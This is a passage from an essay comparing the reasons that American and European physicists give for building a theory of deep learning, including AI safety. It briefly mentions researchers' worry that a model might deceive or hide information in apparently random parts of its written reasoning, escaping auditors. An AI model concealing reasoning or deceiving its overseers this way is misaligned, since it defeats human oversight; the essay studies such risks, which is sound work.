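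### Which variables has the theory found?

One of the best candidates so far is sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss in any direction. At a small distance x from the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, a step of gradient descent with step size η changes x to

(1 − ηλ)x.

If the sharpness λ is greater than 2/η, where η is the step size, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther up the other side. In experiments, sharpness typically rises during training and then levels off near 2/η, which is 200 for a step size of 0.01. This pattern is clearest when every step uses all the training data.

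A regulator who knew a model's sharpness would still not know whether the model would deceive its users or help someone build a weapon, even though this one number can describe the training of a network with a huge number of weights. Simon and colleagues list even the relation between sharpness and generalization as an open question. Scaling laws have a similar limitation, because they predict a model's average loss, not its behavior in a particular situation.

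Methods that trace a model's answers back to its training data are closer to what regulators need. An investigator could use them to look for the documents that contributed to a dangerous answer. Kunin told Imbue that such methods would help with regulation and copyright. Simon and colleagues count some that use the neural tangent kernel among the practical successes of theory. The kernel measures how training on one example changes the model's answer to another.

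The fourth step combines the aims of reliability, oversight and control, which need different kinds of knowledge. Simon and colleagues favor "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds". Average-case predictions can improve reliability in ordinary use, but they don't rule out rare failures. Oversight requires knowledge of a particular network. *Quick Paper Review* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that criticizes the paper, objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms inside any particular network, let alone a rigorous tool for auditing one. Control is the hardest aim, because it may have to work even when a system behaves in ways its designers didn't expect. Simon said that safety is the setting where people would most like guarantees, and that theorists wouldn't have a complete theory of deep learning, comparable to the old generalization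 bounds, for some time.

A physicist might answer the critic that engineers can make a boiler safe without tracking individual molecules. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk by a safety researcher, uses the history of the steam engine to argue that people need a science of AI to prevent disasters. Hohm and Zdeborová use the same history to express a hope for explanation, and Simon and colleagues use it to show how much a theory can explain beyond the machine that inspired it.

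The analogy works for boilers because their main danger depends on pressure and temperature, which are averages over vast numbers of molecules. Nobody has shown that deception or dangerous knowledge in a network depends on a few such averages. With singular learning theory, Hoogland's own approach, researchers try to relate training data to the structures that form inside a model. If they succeed, developers could choose data that produces the behavior they want. This route to alignment is more direct than the one through regulation. Simon and colleagues regard supporters of singular learning theory as pursuing the same goal with different tools.

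### Firmer foundations for interpretability

The last step of the argument is the most developed. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They consider interpretability a mostly qualitative science that relies on human judgment. They hope to state its basic assumptions mathematically and find out when those assumptions hold. The table lists the four assumptions and, for each one, gives an example of how an audit might go wrong if it failed.

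| Assumption | Meaning | Possible failure in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear representability | Each feature, such as "this text is in French", corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activity | A detector that looks along one direction misses the feature |
| Locality | A feature or circuit occupies an identifiable part of the network | Removing that part leaves the behavior in place |
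| Sparsity | Each feature matters on only a small fraction of inputs | Too many features are active at once, and their signals blur |
| Compositionality | Complex computations consist of simpler ones | Understanding the parts doesn't explain the whole |

A short calculation shows why an auditor should care whether these assumptions hold. Suppose that the activity h of n neurons is a sum of features,

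h = Σ a_i v_i,

where a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i is its direction, with length 1. An auditor who wants the strength of feature j can compute

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j),

where the sum now covers the other features. A network can have many more features than neurons, so the directions have to overlap. If they are random, a typical overlap is 1/√n, and k other active features of strength 1 add noise of about √(k/n). With 10,000 neurons, 100 active features produce noise of 0.1, which is tolerable. If 10,000 features are active, the noise is as large as the signal. The detector therefore works only when activity is sparse, and a theory that predicted k from the training data would tell the auditor when to trust it.

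There is some evidence that theorists can supply such foundations. Interpretability researchers discovered that networks trained to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, represent the numbers as waves. In a simple version, the network gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2π(a + b − c)/12),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct hour. Kunin told Imbue that he, Simon and their colleagues had proved why these waves emerge during training. So theorists explained a mechanism that interpretability researchers had found first. Since the task is tiny and its best features were already known, it remains to be seen whether the method will work for language models, where nobody knows the right features in advance. Kunin hopes that it will.

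Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, are a more mixed case. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, trace them to a hypothesis about features that researchers tested in a toy model and then scaled up, so theory led to a practical tool. But the critic on LessWrong, in a discussion below the review, called the toy models arguably more productive than all of deep learning theory, despite being much less sophisticated, because at least one leading AI company uses techniques derived from them. A few days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the same critic conceded that parts of the work on infinitely wide and deep networks were much more interesting than expected, though the original complaint had been about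 usefulness.

Safety also has little influence on the research agenda. Simon and colleagues list ten open directions that they expect theorists to resolve within a decade, and none is a safety problem. The most relevant is the fourth, which is to formally define the features that networks learn and test the four assumptions. Others include predicting the exponents in scaling laws, eliminating the settings that engineers now tune by hand, and explaining why some training algorithms work better than others.

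### A theory could also speed up AI

Progress on several of these questions would help companies build stronger AI. Kunin told Imbue that predicting scaling exponents in advance would be "a huge win for developing more powerful systems". Ganguli's examples of what physics has contributed to AI also support this. They include diffusion models, which he helped invent and which generate images and other data, and the scaling laws that led industry to invest heavily in larger models.

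If theory brings powerful systems sooner, regulators will have less time to prepare for them. Simon and colleagues answer five objections to their program, but not this one. They could reply that the same knowledge can serve safety. Simon compares their best-known practical result, a recipe for carrying training settings from small networks to large ones, to testing a small model of a bridge before building the real one. A developer who knew how dangerous behavior changes with network size could study it in small networks first. Theorists have worked out this relationship for training settings, but not yet for dangerous behavior.

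The effect on capabilities may also be modest. Simon said engineers used the recipe widely around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the critic on LessWrong had heard from deep learning engineers that academic theories of this kind were not useful in practice for large language models. If those engineers are right, theory isn't accelerating AI much, but Simon and colleagues also have less evidence that it is already useful.

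Imbue also funds the research because it expects a better theory to make AI systems "easier to build openly, and harder to monopolize." This addresses the danger that a few companies will hold too much power. But if more people can build powerful systems, misuse could become more likely, so this reason doesn't clearly support the case for safety.

### Goals, and AI that understands itself

Simon and colleagues answer two objections that bear directly on safety. One is that a microscopic theory can't capture a model's high-level behavior, which is what people care about. They reply that researchers can study deep learning as physics, biology or psychology, and will probably need all three. Psychology includes a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They acknowledge that learning mechanics is the farthest from the psychological level and that mechanistic interpretability has to connect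 the two.

The reply is reasonable, but it makes the safety argument depend heavily on interpretability. A system's goals matter most for alignment, and by this account learning mechanics can help with them only if interpretability researchers can build on its results. In the interview, Simon compared this to brain science, where atomic physics is necessary to explain why neurons fire but hardly explains thought. A commenter on the LessWrong review made a stronger case for such lower-level knowledge. Studying single neurons shows how much of the brain's complexity lies inside cells and how much in their organization. A theory of training might similarly show how much of a language model's behavior comes from its data and how much from the learning process.

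The other objection is that AI will understand itself before people do, so human theorists are wasting their time. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, and that breakthroughs will more likely come from scientists working with AI than from AI alone. They add that unless people trust AI to police itself, they will have to oversee it, and a theory that humans can follow would provide "a foot in the door".

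The critic found this set of replies the weakest in the paper, mainly because of doubts that present theory is useful. The prediction about breakthroughs is also uncertain. Ganguli describes systems in which a language model proposes the steps of a proof and a second program checks them, which could produce correct mathematics with little human help. The point about oversight holds even if AI finds the theory first, because people would still need to understand it before relying on it. But this is a reason to make sure that people can follow and check a theory of deep learning, not necessarily that they discover it themselves.

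### What safety researchers want from physics

Greenspan and colleagues start from the safety problem and look for physics that might solve it. They choose renormalization, a family of methods for working out which details of a system matter at a given scale. The simplest example is a chain of spins. Let K be the strength of the coupling between neighbors, divided by the temperature. If a physicist averages over every second spin, the remaining spins behave exactly like a chain with a new coupling K′, where

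tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

If the coupling K starts at 1, three rounds of averaging reduce it to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11, so distant spins hardly influence one another. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under such a procedure and irrelevant if it shrinks. The chain is unusually easy, because on a two-dimensional grid the same averaging creates couplings between distant spins, and the description is no longer exact if they are dropped.

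Greenspan and colleagues want to describe a trained network by a smaller set of features in this way, and to prove that what they leave out can't matter much. Ganguli also hopes for a series of simpler and simpler descriptions, but they add a limit on the error. Changes confined to the discarded directions should not alter some chosen behavior by more than a small amount ε. For a behavior score X = w · h, the limit is easy to find. If w′ is the part of w that lies in the discarded directions, a change of length s in those directions alters X by at most

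s|w′|.

This simple formula doesn't apply to a whole deep network, which transforms its activity nonlinearly at layer after layer.

They say they want such limits because of AI risk. They hope to restrict how far dangerous behavior, such as deception, can be hidden in the fine details of a network. They worry, among other things, that a model might conceal information in apparently random parts of its written reasoning. Their argument is more direct than the one from regulation, because the mathematical result they seek would itself be evidence about safety.

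Greenspan and colleagues haven't yet obtained that result. Their title refers to "worst-case guarantees", but they explain in a footnote that the limit they think achievable is probabilistic. They also warn of what physicists call dangerously irrelevant quantities, which shrink under averaging but still affect large-scale behavior. A network might contain such a feature, and an auditor who ignored it would be falsely reassured. They propose a toy model and a general interpretability tool, but leave both for future work. They write that physics and AI safety "have yet to work together" on a shared safety goal that uses renormalization.

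Safety groups had already tried to bring physics and AI safety together more broadly. In July 2025, Apart Research ran a weekend hackathon called the AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge with the research groups PIBBSS and Timaeus. The organizers asked participants to start with a safety problem and then look for physics that could help.

Four of the organizers' five problem areas would have been familiar to physicists who study learning: interpretability, generalization, the structure of data, and scaling laws with their sudden transitions. But the organizers tied them to safety, for example by suggesting that misalignment can arise when a network's internal model of the world represents goals wrongly. The fifth area was quantitative limits on AI behavior, including rare catastrophic failures and instability among many interacting systems. The organizers also told physicists to ask which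 safety questions physics can't answer, and when a toy model no longer applies. The event offered $2,000 in prizes, so it is evidence of interest more than of a large research program.

The people involved overlap more than the literature suggests. Kunin and Eric Michaud, another co-author of the learning mechanics paper, were mentors at the hackathon. Greenspan's co-authors include theoretical physicists in London and Utrecht, so European physicists sometimes give AI risk as a reason for their work, though these physicists work outside the spin-glass centers in Paris, Lausanne and Italy. Simon and colleagues thank Greenspan, Berman and Hoogland for feedback on their paper, along with Zdeborová and Loureiro, two leading physicists from the European tradition. Giving feedback doesn't imply agreement, but it suggests that these two have come across the safety argument.

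## Do American physics-of-AI institutes give different reasons?

Essays by Ganguli and by Simon and his co-authors gave safety as a reason. American institutes also have to tell funders, applicants and the public why their research matters. Most give reasons a European physicist would recognize: nobody can explain why AI works so well, and a theory would help engineers improve it. Only two of the programs described here, NTT Research's physics-of-AI group and Simplex, emphasize trust, safety or the good of humanity.

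### One project in several announcements

In August 2025 the Simons Foundation, a New York philanthropy that supports basic science, launched the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, with Ganguli as director. The foundation set the collaboration's funding at up to $2 million a year for four years, with a possible three-year extension. Of the 17 members it named, 12 work at American universities, two at EPFL, and one each in Leipzig, Montreal and Taiwan. A month later OneNeuro (2025), a neuroscience initiative at Johns Hopkins University, put the number of lead researchers at 22.

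The foundation wants to discover the principles behind learning, reasoning and creativity by "treating AI as a complex physical system". In its launch announcement, it calls modern AI a black box but doesn't mention danger, trust or alignment.

The universities involved each announced the same project in their own words, so any differences in their reasons probably come from who spoke and which readers they expected. In the University of Maryland's *UMD Physicist Selected for Prestigious Simons Collaboration*, the physicist Maissam Barkeshli wants to explain why AI improves so predictably with size, and hopes a theory will bring its energy use closer to the brain's. The university adds that the black-box problem has become more urgent as AI spreads through society, but it doesn't name any harm. Cengiz Pehlevan's group at Harvard, in *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural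 Computation*, gives its purpose as "to understand and improve" how large networks learn.

EPFL's announcement is much like these. In *EPFL joins global Simons quest to unlock the science behind AI*, Papageorgiou (2025) writes that the project will "help guide the future of AI", but doesn't explain how. Zdeborová gives two reasons that are more specific, to make AI more efficient and to discover "the fundamental laws that govern the very emergence of intelligence". The second reason comes from the same curiosity she had expressed in earlier texts. She also mentioned efficiency in her 2024 interview, but not in her 2020 comment.

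Ganguli gives a reason about alignment, although he doesn't use the word. In Stanford University's *Three reasons why universities are crucial for understanding AI*, he compares training a network to teaching a child, whom adults correct without knowing what happens in the child's brain. But he says "it's not clear that we're baking in the same empathy", and he calls present attempts to give language models human values ad hoc. The suggested remedy is that researchers who understand how data, architecture and learning interact could control the process by choosing the right data. Ganguli doesn't describe data that would teach a network to care about people, and the project's main goals are to explain abilities such as creativity and reasoning.

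Ganguli also argues that universities should do this work because companies put performance first and keep their findings secret. Zdeborová had made a similar case in 2020 that physicists should study AI, but she appealed to a gap in scientific method, while Ganguli appealed to AI's importance to society.

Safety is probably not the usual American reason for this project. Unlike Stanford's announcement, Harvard's and Maryland's don't mention human values, and they are closer to EPFL's.

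A year later, the collaboration held its annual meeting in New York. The organizers say in the program for the Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation Annual Meeting* that they want a deeper understanding that leads to "better, more efficient, and more robust AI". Ganguli again calls the lack of scientific understanding alarming. None of the eight speakers proposes to discuss safety or alignment. Pehlevan plans to discuss cheaper training and mentions that industry has adopted some of the ideas.

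Andrew Saxe of University College London comes closest to a safety question. Companies first train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Saxe asks whether the second stage creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more likely to appear. In a solvable model, the first stage limits what the second can achieve. But in experiments, transformers learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems that had been nearly impossible for them. They first got better at single steps, then learned to combine several steps into one. A developer who tested a model for dangerous abilities only after the first stage might therefore miss some, but Saxe presents the work as a guide to dividing computing power between the stages.

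### An institute mainly for physics

The NSF AI Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI) is older and has more money. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced it in August 2020 with roughly $20 million over five years. According to MIT News' *National Science Foundation announces MIT-led Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions*, it began with 27 senior investigators, 16 of them at MIT. In June 2026 the NSF renewed it for five years and raised its annual funding from $4 million to $4.98 million, as MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute* reported.

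IAIFI gives its goal as "to advance physics knowledge and galvanize AI research innovation", and it focuses mostly on physics. IAIFI's *Domain Impact* divides the institute's research into four areas. Researchers in three of them (theoretical physics, experimental physics and astrophysics) use AI to study nature, for example to search for dark matter. The fourth, Foundational AI, includes robust and interpretable AI. James Halverson, who belongs to both IAIFI and the Simons Collaboration, told Northeastern University (2026) that AI can help people do better physics, and that the reverse, physics helping people understand AI, is "less expected".

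IAIFI's researchers also tend to build physics into new AI systems instead of explaining existing ones. At the launch, deputy director Mike Williams gave the example of translational symmetry, the principle that the laws of nature are the same everywhere. In image recognition, this means that a cat is still a cat if it appears elsewhere in the picture. A network that looks for one feature at 10,000 positions in a 10,000-pixel image needs 100 million weights if each position has its own weight for every pixel, but only nine if all positions share the same three-by-three detector. Building in physics this way is closer to Coveney and Highfield's "Big AI" than to the solvable models of the spin-glass tradition.

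The institute does give reliability as a reason. It says trustworthy AI is "as important for physics discovery as it is for other applications", and that its researchers use physics to make AI tools more robust. In slides about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, IAIFI researchers describe algorithms that must keep up with data arriving 40 million times per second and discard most of it. AI makes most of these choices, and nobody can recover discarded data. The researchers therefore want formal guarantees about how the algorithms behave when the detector is unstable or imprecise.

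One possible guarantee limits how fast a network's score f can change. Suppose that for any two inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ λ|x − x′|.

A measurement error of size s then changes the score by at most λs. With λ = 2 and s = 0.05, the error can't cause a collision to be lost if its true score is more than 0.1 above the threshold for keeping it. This guarantee covers the worst case, but it doesn't show that the score is a good measure of scientific interest. Mézard wanted guarantees of this kind for deep learning, and IAIFI's physicists have an immediate use for them in preventing the loss of scientific data.

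Neither of the MIT announcements gives safety in the wider sense as a reason for the institute. In 2020 the NSF's director hoped that the new AI institutes would sustain "American leadership and competitiveness". Max Tegmark of MIT co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, but in the same announcement he spoke of two great mysteries, "how our universe works and how intelligence works". A launch announcement therefore may not cover everything an institute's members care about.

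The 2026 renewal is more about understanding AI. The institute's leaders want to go deeper into the "physics of AI", and MIT News describes systems with built-in physics as "more reliable, interpretable, and data-efficient". Zdeborová and Mézard gave the same reasons, except for data efficiency.

### Where safety is part of the mission

The Aspen Center for Physics in Colorado hosted a 2026 meeting on theoretical physics and AI, after earlier ones in 2019 and 2023. Google DeepMind paid for junior researchers to attend. The organizers, who include Pehlevan and two other members of the Simons Collaboration, wrote that theory was struggling to keep pace with practice. They hoped to explain successful methods and eventually guide "the development of better architectures and algorithms", and they didn't mention safety.

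NTT Research, the Silicon Valley research company of the Japanese telecommunications group NTT, gave a different reason. It launched its Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group in April 2025 to improve "understanding, trust and control" of AI, and the heading of its press release included the phrase "Trust and Safety Outcomes" (NTT Research, 2025). The group has a core team of three led by the physicist Hidenori Tanaka, and it planned to work with Ganguli.

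The first part of its mission is to understand AI well enough to build ethics in "from within" instead of patching a network through fine-tuning, the extra training that companies use to improve a finished model's behavior. The second is to create "systematically controllable" settings in which to watch AI learn step by step. The third is to repair trust between people and AI, partly through better control of data. In the second part, "control" means an experimenter's control over the conditions, while the press release's phrase "control of AI" presumably means human direction of the system.

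NTT gives safety as one of its reasons but doesn't say whether it has misuse, accidents or loss of control in mind. It lists three earlier achievements, and only one of them, a method for reducing bias in language models, directly concerns ethics. The other two are a method for removing unneeded weights and findings on how AI learns concepts.

The company also has a commercial reason to talk about trust. NTT Research's current web page, *PAI Lab*, calls trustworthiness and safety "critical to industry applications and governance of AI adoption". It also quotes Marie Curie's remark that nothing in life is to be feared, only understood. Understanding a system could reassure customers, but it could also reveal that the system is more dangerous than they thought.

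NTT's account of its history suggests that its reasons changed over time. Its researchers first studied the black box to save energy, and the company says safety became critical as AI advanced. But trust was already a theme when NTT funded an earlier program at Harvard. Computer Weekly's *NTT Research focused on ‘physics of intelligence’* quoted a hope for systems that are "unbiased, trustworthy and green".

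Simplex has the most explicit mission. One of Simplex's founders describes, on the website of the American nonprofit Astera, using a mathematical framework for prediction to study what neural networks represent internally. The founders want to use this research "to solve interpretability all the way" and help make advanced AI "compatible with humanity", which is alignment in a broad sense.

### Essays and reviews from 2020 and 2021

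Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, American physicists were no more likely than Zdeborová to mention safety. Bahri and colleagues published their review online a few months before her 2020 comment. In their introduction and summary, they give more weight to engineering than she does. They call the design of deep networks "a highly practiced art" and want a theory powerful enough to guide it. They also hope for a unified theory of artificial and biological networks.

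Their work on random networks shows how theory can guide design. If each layer multiplies a signal by 1.1, the signal is about 14,000 times as strong after 100 layers. If each layer multiplies it by 0.9, less than a thirty-thousandth remains. Either way, the network is hard to train. Theorists can calculate how large the random starting weights should be to keep the factor close to 1.

The same theory helps explain why depth is useful. With large enough random weights, a deep network stretches and folds its inputs, so a short curve of inputs gets longer by roughly a constant factor at each layer. In a network with one hidden layer, the length can grow at most as the square root of the number of neurons. If 20 layers each double the length, the curve becomes about a million times longer. Ignoring constant factors, a network with one hidden layer would need a trillion neurons to match that.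 Bahri and colleagues caution that theorists still don't know when depth helps with the natural tasks people want AI to learn.

Bahri and colleagues do warn about reliability in a footnote to their review, where they urge extreme caution with generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce data that a second can't distinguish from real examples. Physicists had begun using these networks to imitate physical systems. The samples look convincing but often leave out much of the variety in the real data, which can lead to "silently inaccurate conclusions". Zdeborová used similar worries about AI in physics to argue for a theory, while Bahri and colleagues were advising users.

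Five of the six worked at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, so their interest in engineering isn't surprising. Zdeborová worked at a public research institute in France, so the type of employer may explain this difference just as well as the continent does.

*Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts, 2021) is a better match for Zdeborová's comment because it is also an essay written to recruit physicists. Roberts starts by counting the quantities that a physical theory has to specify. If a system has N parts and any group of them can interact with its own strength, there are about 2^N strengths to measure, or about 10^30 for 100 parts. If only pairs interact, the number falls to 4,950. If the parts form a ring and only neighbors interact, it falls to 100, and if the interaction is also the same everywhere, it falls to one. Physicists can therefore measure a quantity once and use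 it to predict many other experiments.

Roberts thinks that successful networks also have a simple description, though not in terms of their weights. Someone who had all 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3 could calculate its answer to any question, but couldn't explain it. In networks with infinitely wide layers, theorists can replace the parameters with correlations between pairs of inputs. This description is too simple, because such networks don't learn new features. When the layers have finite width, the corrections to this description grow in proportion to depth divided by width. Roberts concludes that this ratio should be small but not zero, so that a network can learn features without becoming unstable.

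His reasons are curiosity, explanation and a possible "direct impact" on leading AI models. He also wants to know why a network gives a particular answer (interpretability). He says less than Zdeborová about when people can trust the answer.

Unlike her, Roberts suggests in a footnote considering the physical limits on computation when assessing "concerns about human existential risk" from AI. Anyone who imagines an agent with unlimited computing power, he writes, should also imagine the universe it would have to live in, which would be entirely unlike ours. This is a caution about certain arguments for AI risk, not a reason for his research program. It has limited force, because an AI system could be very dangerous while using far less computing power than physics allows.

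IAIFI later summarized Roberts's essay online for a wider audience and added a reason, about reliability, that he hadn't given. The summary includes the sentence "The stakes are real" and refers to AI's use in medical diagnosis and infrastructure.

*A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018), an earlier review, gives more personal reasons. It points to the growth of large datasets, argues that physicists are "uniquely situated to benefit from and contribute to" machine learning, and says that knowing the subject will help them get jobs.

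### Continent, year or audience?

Of the 2026 texts, those by Ganguli and by Simon and colleagues mention safety, while those by Huang and Deng and by Zecchina and Perrupato don't. But the first two are American essays and the others are reviews from Asia and Italy, so the table adds texts for a fairer comparison.

| Text | Country | Year | Kind of text | AI risk or alignment as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
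| Zdeborová | France | 2020 | Essay for physicists | No |
| Bahri and colleagues | US | 2020 | Review (introduction and summary) | No |
| Roberts | US | 2021 | Essay for physicists | No, though a footnote mentions existential risk |
| NTT Research | US | 2025 | Company press release | Yes, without details |
| Simons Foundation | US | 2025 | Launch announcement | No |
| Papageorgiou | Switzerland | 2025 | University announcement | No |
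| Stanford University | US | About 2025 | University article for the public | Yes |
| Simons Foundation | US | 2026 | Program of a research meeting | No |
| Huang and Deng | Japan and China | 2026 | Review | No |
| Ganguli | US | 2026 | Essay for general readers | Yes |
| Simon and colleagues | US | 2026 | Essay for researchers | Yes |

Neither country nor year fully explains who gives safety as a reason. American texts from the same years give different reasons, and safety is missing from the Simons meeting and from Huang and Deng's review in 2026. But the table has no example of safety as a reason before 2025. Public concern about AI grew after ChatGPT appeared, and NTT's account of its own history fits that timing.

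Ganguli's texts are the best evidence for the effect of audience, because comparing them keeps the person and the country the same. He gave scientific and engineering reasons in the review with Bahri. He raised human values in Stanford's article and alignment in his Dædalus essay, both for general readers. When he introduced his project to fellow researchers in September 2026, after the essay had appeared, his abstract mentioned neither. An abstract has little space for such reasons, but this one did call the lack of understanding alarming.

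Simon and colleagues are an exception, since they wrote mainly for researchers and still included a paragraph on safety. But like Ganguli in Dædalus, they were arguing for a whole research program, and so had to say why it matters. Someone presenting results to colleagues can usually take that for granted. Zdeborová and Roberts also made such a case without giving safety as a reason, so the kind of text seems to matter most in combination with the year.

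Matthieu Wyart's career offers a smaller test of whether the reasons differ by continent. In 2020 he and other EPFL physicists, writing as Geiger and colleagues, set out to explain how deep learning beats the curse of dimensionality. By 2025 the Simons Foundation listed him at Johns Hopkins, although EPFL's announcement still listed him as one of its professors. At the 2026 meeting he asked how much data a network needs to learn the structure of language. His talk was to include the first theory that predicts the exponents in scaling laws for modern language models trained on natural text, when the amount of data limits performance. After his affiliation changed, he still wanted to explain why learning succeeds and how much data it takes.

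European laboratories and schools publish few texts that closely resemble an American institute's mission statement. Biroli and Gabrié's course page and the Les Houches announcement describe what students will learn. Zdeborová made a case for understanding in her 2019 slides, but she was teaching a summer school, not seeking support for an institute. The closest match for the Aspen meeting is a notice for a single talk, the University of Stuttgart's *Towards a theory of deep learning*. The speaker planned to discuss four challenges for a theory that "has not quite kept the pace" with practice, and the Aspen organizers give nearly the same reason for their meeting.

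The two communities also overlap too much for a simple contrast. Ganguli wrote a review with Gabrié, and Lucibello and Zecchina of Bocconi University, cited here as Gabrié and colleagues. In 2020 Zdeborová cited the review by Bahri and Ganguli's group, and named two programs in California as places where physicists and machine-learning researchers had recently exchanged ideas. She and Krzakala now belong to Ganguli's collaboration, and she and Loureiro gave Simon and colleagues feedback on their paper.

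American and European institutes may still differ, because NTT's group and Simplex are both American and none of the European laboratories or schools discussed here has a comparable mission. But NTT's group belongs to a company that sells technology, so its closest European counterpart would be a corporate laboratory, not a university department in Paris or Lausanne. Individual physicists are also hard to compare, because the sources discussed here include no recent essay for general readers by someone in the European spin-glass tradition. The closest is Zdeborová's 2024 interview, in which the interviewer chose the questions.
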